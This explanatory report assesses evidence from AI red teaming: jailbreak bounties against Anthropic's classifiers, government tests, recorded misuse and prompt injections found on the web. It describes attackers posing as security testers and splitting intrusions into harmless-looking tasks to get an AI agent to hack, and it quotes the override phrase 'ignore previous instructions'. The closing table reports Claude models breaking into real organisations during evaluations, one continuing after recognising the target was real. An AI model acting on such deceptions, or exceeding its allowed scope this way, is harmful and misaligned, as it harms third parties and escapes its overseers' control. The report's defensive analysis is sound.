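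That is a good reason to discount some of the nine reports, but it also weakens the evidence for the classifiers. Participants put effort into fooling the grader, while a criminal would have put that effort into getting useful answers. Participants also earned the reward for an answer with only half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for a better jailbreak.

One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced its success to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and they didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense when judging the classifiers, but an attacker could have used the bug just as well as a flaw in the classifiers.

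The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Hardly anyone would use a chatbot that refused so many requests, so Anthropic couldn't realistically have sold the system that the bounty hunters failed to break.

### From 86% to 4.4% on a fixed test

Anthropic then trained cheaper classifiers with a more detailed list of harmless content, to block only information about chemical weapons. It tested them with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

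This was a better fixed test than most because it included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training examples. But the researchers chose the blocking thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak dataset each threshold caught, which may have slightly inflated the result. More importantly, none of the prompts changed in response to what the classifiers blocked. The retests of 12 other defences by Nasr and colleagues show how misleading a test with unchanging prompts can be.

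### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past the classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

| | Bounty programme | Automated test | Open challenge |
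|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | Not applicable | 3,700 hours |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback to attackers | Usually one retry after grading | None | Automatic grading during the challenge |
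| Result | No report answered all ten | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

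On 9 February, according to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found". That was accurate under the contest's rules, but the person who passed already had detailed answers to all eight questions, which is what an attacker would have wanted.

Anthropic's total of 339 participants may be too low. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the total probably leaves out those who tried but did not pass any level.

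Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses they found.

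### What "no break in 3,000 hours" supports

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in N hours is:

e^(−rN)

This falls to about 5% when rN = 3. If testers find nothing in N hours, we can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ N, which for 3,000 hours is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. A slightly lower rate is still possible, and at that rate a crowd working for 3,700 hours would find three or four.

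The difference between the bounty programme and the open challenge could easily be luck. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours in both, the bounty hunters had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The changes to the system and the attackers probably mattered too, but a difference of one success isn't enough to show it.

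The calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which is doubtful. The 183 bounty hunters averaged about 26 hours each and the 339 public participants about 11. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, hundreds of people working for 11 hours each might never find it. Many of them will also have spent those hours on the same well-known tricks.

### Four versions tested for the January 2026 update

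*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty programmes against four versions of the classifiers. The first was a new implementation of the original design that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks for it, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of testing while refusing 44% of traffic, so its strict thresholds probably explain part of its success, though the underlying models and the rewards had also changed.

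Attackers had beaten the original design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to disguise its answer from the output classifier. The second version therefore uses a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the user's message. The third saves money by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version does the first check with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity.

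Cunningham and colleagues mainly counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", methods that get the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. This count includes near misses that an all-or-nothing rule would leave out.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
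| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three newer versions together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original design's rate, so the improvement is probably real. The evidence that the final version is safer than the two-stage one is much weaker. If both had the same underlying rate of 0.9 per 100,000, bounty hunters would have found no more than one vulnerability in the final version about 48% of the time.

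Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. By the calculation above, this rules out only discovery rates higher than about one per 580 hours, a weaker bound than the original bounty programme provided. But this version flagged just 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, few enough that Anthropic could use it in practice.

Some of the jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam using two attacks of the kind that beat the original design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They still considered the attacks worrying, because the difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces the model's accuracy less.

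A footnote about the two-stage version has the most useful comparison between attackers, because they faced the same defence. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had missed weaknesses that better-equipped people could find.

### Government experts and automated attacks

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, also found universal jailbreaks while testing several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic changed the design in response.

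In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). They believe it is the first fully automated attack to do so. The name "Constitutional Classifiers" covers several versions, so the attack may not beat the final one. It also makes human hours a less useful measure, since a program can keep searching unattended.

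The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first system and over 7 hours from the second, about 40 times as long. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

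An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak, which took 7 hours. Expert time therefore measures how hard it is to discover a jailbreak only when no published one works.

A single pair of systems also can't establish a trend across the industry. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says that recent models from some companies take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others about 5 hours. The time also ranges from 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to Davies. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong results on biological weapons just before people post jailbreaks for something else.

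Results from 2026 don't show a further increase from hours to days. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card (its published safety report) for GPT-5.6 describes universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar methods. These tests concerned hacking, so the times aren't directly comparable with the 7 hours for biological misuse.

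An expert with inside information about a safeguard may need far less time to find a vulnerability than an equally skilled outsider. The averages that Cunningham and colleagues report also leave out everyone who worked just as long as the successful testers without finding one. A more informative record would give the hours, access, tools and experience of every tester, including the unsuccessful ones.

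### The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that included classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

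According to Anthropic, a bypass of the safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern.

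Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding didn't contradict that result, because it was a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned at launch that those would exist. But the testing didn't show how a government would react to one.

Anthropic argues that the finding was minor because, in its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model could produce the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although it says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

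The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. That figure measures how well Anthropic fixed one weakness, and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations that Amazon's researchers didn't try. Another claimed bypass is still disputed. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a well-known jailbreaker posted examples soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied they showed a real break of its core safeguards.

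After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on (its universality), how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Universality is only one of the four factors, so a narrow jailbreak can still receive a serious rating.

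A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however many tasks it works on. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Finding it just before then would have been serious, but finding it today would score 0 because every scanner detects it. This rule could become too lenient as AI models improve. If several widely available models were equally easy to jailbreak for the same dangerous task, each new jailbreak might score 0, even though attackers could use any of them.

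## Attacks recorded in the real use of AI systems

In early 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on people who misuse its models, and Anthropic and Google now publish similar ones. Researchers have also searched the public web for instructions planted to mislead AI systems. Calculating red teams' coverage would require a list of real attacks, and these sources together are the closest thing to one.

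Expel could count red-team exercises and real intrusions in the same company records. The AI reports mostly describe selected cases, so readers can use them to compare the kinds of attack but not how often each occurs.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. To gather intelligence, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

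Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be a red team. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate to a copy that couldn't see the rest of the plan.

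Researchers had already described both kinds of trick. Shen and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks that people had shared online, and took their paper's title, *Do Anything Now*, from one that tells the model to play a character without rules. Panfilov and colleagues listed splitting a request into pieces among the methods that people had discovered in earlier research. But testers who know that role play works on a chatbot may not have tested whether it can get an agent to spend days breaking into networks. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether its own testers had tried this.

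Many tests judge one response at a time, so they would have missed the attack even if the testers had told the same lies. A judge who read GTG-1002's requests separately would probably have passed most of them. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A red team that measures only how often a model refuses does not learn how quickly the developer would notice such a pattern.

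Claude often overstated what it had found, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. A judge that counts any compliant answer as a success would have counted these too.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, appeared in the same month as Anthropic's report and describes a similar deception. An attacker asked Google's Gemini model to identify weaknesses on a system they had compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which people legally break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. The attacker kept using this excuse for several weeks, including for phishing. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used the case to strengthen the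 model and its classifiers.

A model usually can't check who is talking to it, and real security testers send much the same requests as criminals. If developers trained models to refuse everyone who claims to be a tester, they would lose honest customers and deprive defenders of a useful tool. Attackers do pose as testers, so a red team that reported this weakness would be reporting something relevant, but the developer might already know about it and have no easy way to fix it.

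### Misuse that a jailbreak test would miss

Some misuse may require little deception of the AI system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) adds that one fraud offered fake legal services and that these operations use long-standing tactics.

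A romance scammer who wants an affectionate message can ask for one just as an honest suitor might. The reply breaks no obvious rule, and the harm comes from what the scammer does with it. A red team looking for forbidden answers would find nothing wrong. Evidence from outside the conversation can help reveal this kind of misuse. When investigating one influence operation, OpenAI matched posts by six different X accounts to a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT account.

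Criminals may also use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a post introducing the same report. If one model refuses to help with a step, they can try another. Each developer's red team could then correctly report that its own model refuses some essential part of a fraud, even though a criminal could get help with every part by using several models.

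The attackers' access may also differ from the testers'. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They stole one target's keys to an AI service and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A red team normally works through its own account, whereas a stolen key gives an attacker an account with an innocent history, and banning the attacker's own accounts doesn't stop them.

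According to Anthropic, one of these attackers also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If true, the same person was both a bounty hunter and a real attacker, which is modest evidence that bounty hunters can find weaknesses criminals would use. But this is only one criminal's claim, and it concerns the security of companies, not jailbreaks.

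The most frequent attack on a developer may have little to do with jailbreaks. Google (2026) reported in February that it had frequently seen private companies around the world use "model extraction", which means questioning a model at length to copy its abilities. Each question can be harmless, so a contest that pays people to make a model break its rules wouldn't find this weakness. Google had not seen advanced hacking groups of the kind states sponsor attack leading models or AI products directly, as opposed to misusing them.

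### Instructions planted on public web pages

Prompt injections are easier for outsiders to study than misuse, because anyone can search public web pages for them. Researchers published several such searches in 2026.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for pages containing any of 3,963 suspicious phrases, which they had compiled from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Data from two services that scan internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

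For its April 2026 study, *AI threats in the wild*, Google also searched for known phrases, using several editions of the same archive, then had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data. *Fooling AI Agents* doesn't explain how the pages got into that data, so its percentages can't be applied to the web as a whole.

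The table gives the aims that Khodayari and colleagues assigned to all 15,387 injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
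| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these are very different from the thefts that researchers usually worry about. In Common Crawl, the sites' own operators had planted about 81% of the injections, and the usual targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. A blogger who tells such a program to print random numbers is interfering with somebody's AI system, so this counts as prompt injection, but the blogger may see it as keeping unwanted programs off the site.

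The number of injections is also a poor measure of how many people planted them. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the total. Four of the ten most common templates each came from a single site that repeated the text across hundreds of pages.

Google likewise found pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI search results, and instructions telling AI agents to go away. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and these looked like experiments. It also found commands to delete a visitor's files, but thought they were unlikely to work.

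Unit 42 drew a more alarming conclusion from similar material, that attackers are actively weaponising prompt injection. It classes 14.2% of the injections in its data as attempts to destroy data, and rates these as critical. But it rates severity by the harm an injection would do if it worked, and doesn't estimate how likely it is to work. One of its critical cases is a hidden line on a website telling any AI that reads the page to delete its database.

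Some of Unit 42's other cases had a clearer criminal purpose. In December 2025 it reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The page contained 24 such attempts, using disguises such as invisible characters, encoded text and several languages. The attackers had labelled some of the techniques in the page's code. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working ad checker.

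Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports a similar case. In March 2026, the company found programs on its platform containing instructions meant to mislead the AI system that checks for malicious code. In both cases the target was an AI system acting as a guard, whereas the agents in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces carry out tasks for a user. Criminals benefit from getting past a guard, so tests of such systems are likely to be highly relevant.

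### How simple the planted instructions were

Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% simply told the model to drop its current task and do something else. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the injections relied on persuasion, such as claiming special authority. Some still used the "do anything now" character named in the title of Shen and colleagues' paper.

Researchers have a wider range of attack methods than the attackers seen in real use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks and divides the methods into heuristic ones, which follow rules of thumb, and ones that a program optimises. Google didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, even ones using data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

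The planted instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, giving each model the page in four different formats. The models obeyed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. Small models obeyed most often, at a rate of 8% when they received plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Some of the instructions failed only because the page was longer than the model could process.

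The search attack used by Nasr and colleagues did far better, though the tests are too different to measure the gap precisely, since one involved summaries and the other agents with tools. The search program could also learn from hundreds of tries, whereas someone who plants a line on a web page usually gets no reply, and so has little to learn from. (A serious attacker could practise on their own copy of an AI product first.)

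The searches also make real injections look simpler than they are. If researchers search for variations on "ignore previous instructions", nearly everything they find will tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, so the 99% figure partly reflects the search terms. The searches would miss a subtle injection that reads like ordinary text, one in another language, or one inside an image. They could also miss an optimised attack that looks like gibberish, which needn't contain any of the phrases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limitation, because the security company found its ten examples by searching for a few stock phrases.

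The searches also confirm one another less well than they seem to, because Google used the same archive as Khodayari and colleagues. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A site can show an injection only to particular AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page. The archive does not include emails or private documents, where a thief would have more reason to plant instructions.

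Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be anywhere from a few pages to thousands.

### A serious flaw that attackers apparently left alone

EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could email an employee planted instructions, and Copilot could then leak the company's data without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means the flaw was in a product people used. Security researchers found it, Microsoft fixed it, and there appears to be no public report of an attacker using it.

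This could be a success for testing, because the researchers found the flaw before attackers did and the repair removed the opportunity to exploit it. But any testing Microsoft did before release had either missed EchoLeak or failed to get it fixed.

Attackers may also have had little interest in the weakness. Criminals already had phishing and stolen passwords, which can expose the same emails without any knowledge of how Copilot works. This fits Google's explanation for the lack of advanced injections, which is that such attacks seemed exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

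Google's search found none of the published data-theft prompts, although attackers had had months to copy them. This weakly supports this second explanation, because Google searched web pages and EchoLeak arrived by email. A third possibility is that someone did use EchoLeak and nobody noticed, which is easy to imagine because the attack requires no action from the victim.

Microsoft might be able to narrow down the explanations by searching old emails for similar instructions, where it still has them and its customers agree. Finding none would make secret use less likely, but it wouldn't show whether attackers didn't know about the flaw or didn't want to use it, because there would be no such emails in either case. A better test would be whether criminals start using similar flaws in assistants whose owners are slow to repair them.

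### Attackers who don't appear in the records

The records contain only attacks that somebody detected. Suppose 900 attackers use a crude trick that a developer detects half the time, and 100 use a subtle one that it detects 5% of the time. The developer will record 450 crude attacks and 5 subtle ones. Subtle attacks will appear to be about 1% of the total when they are 10%, and anyone who plans a red team's work from the records will neglect them.

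Even the larger collections of recorded attacks are affected by which kinds of misuse are easiest to spot. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. That may be what most attackers want from Claude, but a request for malware is also easier to spot than a request to tidy up a spreadsheet of stolen addresses.

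Developers then choose which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This choice biases the published record in the opposite direction, towards sophisticated attackers. Anthropic also writes that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but a selection of unusual cases can't show how common the method has become.

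Developers also have a stake in which attacks they report. A case that ends with a ban makes a company look vigilant, and a case in which a model does most of a spy's work also advertises the model. An attack that went unnoticed for a year would be more embarrassing to publish. Each company sees mainly the part of an attack that involves its own systems, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only what GTG-1002 did with Claude. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, there may be no provider to record the attack.

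Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini's records. Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit intended for a wide-scale attack, and it believed the exploit had been developed with the help of AI. It thinks that finding the exploit early may have prevented the attack. Investigating break-ins can reveal attackers whom no AI provider has caught, but an exploit reveals little about how its author got a model to help.

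Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse recorded in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months that the report covers, and only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or Anthropic may have failed to detect those who got past the safeguards.

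The simple attacks on record are poor evidence that attackers can't carry out harder ones. The attacker who told Gemini about a capture-the-flag exercise needed only one new excuse after one refusal, and so had no reason to prepare anything more sophisticated. Contestants in Gray Swan's arena have had to become more skilled as models have improved, and criminals would face the same pressure.

Some attackers already adapt when a defence blocks them. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected until it passed. Nasr and colleagues' search attack uses the same loop of trying, scoring and revising, but against AI models. A group that can automate this loop against security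 products could probably also use it against a model's safeguards once simply lying to the model stops working.

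## Which lessons of security testing carry over to AI

Some of the attackers in developers' records combined tricks on a model with ordinary hacking, such as stealing the keys to somebody else's AI service. A red team that only types prompts into a chat window would never try such hacking, though one used to testing company networks might think of it early. Researchers disagree about how far AI red teams should copy traditional security testers.

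### Three views of the job

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest way in, through either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one isn't imitating an attacker. Security testers have well-maintained tools, established procedures for reporting flaws, and formal agreements about what a team may do. They have already adapted these to the internet and cloud services, and Sinha and colleagues think adapting them to AI would take less work than starting again.

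A review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams found that none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the AI papers reported planning before a test or searching for flaws in the surrounding software. Published papers are only a rough guide to practice, however, because most hired teams keep their reports confidential.

Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bounty schemes and centres for reporting flaws. They fear that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, so somebody has to test the combination. Their argument is convincing for an assistant that reads email and can send files, but less so when the model's reply is itself the harm, as when a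 chatbot gives bad advice to a person in distress. The tester then has no break-in to imitate, and experience of hacking networks won't help them recognise a bad reply. Sinha and colleagues concede part of the objection by recommending that testers consult psychologists in such cases.

Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in finished models, when red teaming began as a way to question plans. They want red teams involved in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. A team might ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI, and at the last what will happen to the stored data. Some failures come from decisions made before anyone writes code, and prompting the finished model may never reveal them.

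If a red team is responsible for every kind of problem, it is hard to hold to account for the ones it misses. Measuring its coverage of the weaknesses attackers use wouldn't help, because that would leave out problems such as a decision to build the wrong product. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more manageable division of labour, in which red teams identify failures and field tests measure how common those failures are in regular use.

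Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from Microsoft's experience that red teams should attack whole systems. In one test, they found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal resources with a malicious file. The flaw was unrelated to the model, and the service's owners fixed it by updating and isolating the component. In another test, testers used planted instructions to make an application write and run a program that extracted private data. Testing the model alone would have missed the first weakness and probably the second.

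These are selected examples, with no count of how many findings came from models and how many from the software around them. They show that system tests find extra weaknesses, but not how a team should divide a limited budget. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the same model might help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that the second use is much riskier. A developer that sells one model to thousands of companies can't test every product they will build with it, so somebody still has to test the model by itself.

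All three groups want testers to look beyond the model. Some security practices carry over to this work better than others. Majumdar and colleagues themselves warn that the transfer "may not hold", because AI outputs vary and the harm depends heavily on people.

### Independent testers

At Y-12, the company that supplied the guards also helped plan the tests of those guards, and some guards saw the scenarios beforehand. AI developers have a similar interest in easy tests, and outsiders find weaknesses that a developer's own programme misses. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in a version of the company's classifiers that the bounty hunters had failed to break.

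An outside tester of unreleased models still depends on the developer for access and time. Irregular, an Israeli company that measures how well such models can hack, typically runs thousands of simulations on several models within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Threat-led tests of banks, by contrast, last at least 12 weeks. An automated attacker can do far more in an hour than a person can, but people have little time in three days to review what it did.

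Developers may also hire the same outside testers. Irregular has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If all four rely on its scenarios, they share whatever it overlooks. In 2026, one of the firm's mistakes let their models attack real organisations during tests.

Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the companies then disclosed it separately, with Google last, in September. Irregular timed its own report to follow its customers' statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in August it had declined to say whether any other clients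 were affected. Irregular may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting the victims, but a tester that lets its clients speak first is not fully independent of them.

Harm from AI is often a matter of judgement, so the person who decides whether an attack succeeded also needs to be independent. The developer usually writes the rules a chatbot must follow, and if it also chooses the judge, hiring an outside attacker does less to make the test independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that in fields such as medicine, neither they nor a language model could reliably assess the answers, so they had to find specialists. A developer that wants an independent verdict may therefore need to hire an outside expert as well as an outside attacker.

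Uninvited testers would be the most independent, but Sinha and colleagues note that leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research, so an outsider may break the rules by looking for weaknesses.

### Scenarios drawn from real attackers

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to start from intelligence about known attackers, as threat-led tests of banks do. They cite criticism of jailbreak researchers for ignoring easier routes to the same result, such as finding the forbidden information with a web search. A red team that started from a criminal's aim would notice when the criminal could achieve it without the model.

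Red teams can now base their tests on real attackers, because developers publish accounts of spies and fraudsters who misuse their models. Irregular already does this partly. It designed one of its tests around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants data from a production database, a threat that it and its partners had identified as important.

Intelligence about attackers goes out of date faster for AI than for most other targets. A bank that tests its helpdesk against a gang known for impersonating staff can reuse the scenario for as long as it has a helpdesk. But a new AI model may have abilities that make a previously useless attack work. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a request disguised in an encoding. A small model can't read the encoding, so the test is probably a waste of time, but a larger model can read it and may obey the request. A red team that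 relied on last year's incidents would miss attacks that have just become possible.

Sinha and colleagues also accept speculative scenarios, provided that researchers state the attacker's aims and resources and keep to them. A larger share of such scenarios seems reasonable for AI than the EU allows in tests of banks, because the record of attacks on AI is short and the models change within months. The drawback is that attackers may never use some of the weaknesses these scenarios reveal.

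Some of the harms that AI red teams look for involve no attacker. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, and repeated the request 50 times to see whether it drew men or women. Knowing how ordinary people use the product helps in designing such a test, but intelligence about criminals does not.

### Limits on scope when the tester is an AI agent

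A human tester who is unsure what the rules of engagement for a network test allow can call the client, and one who breaks the rules can lose their job or be prosecuted. Evaluators of AI models increasingly use an AI agent as the attacker to find out how well it can hack. The agent has to work out what is allowed from its instructions and whatever it can observe.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that used Irregular's environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was on because of a misunderstanding between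 the two companies.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model attacked real systems.

| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, but decided it was in a simulation |
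| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

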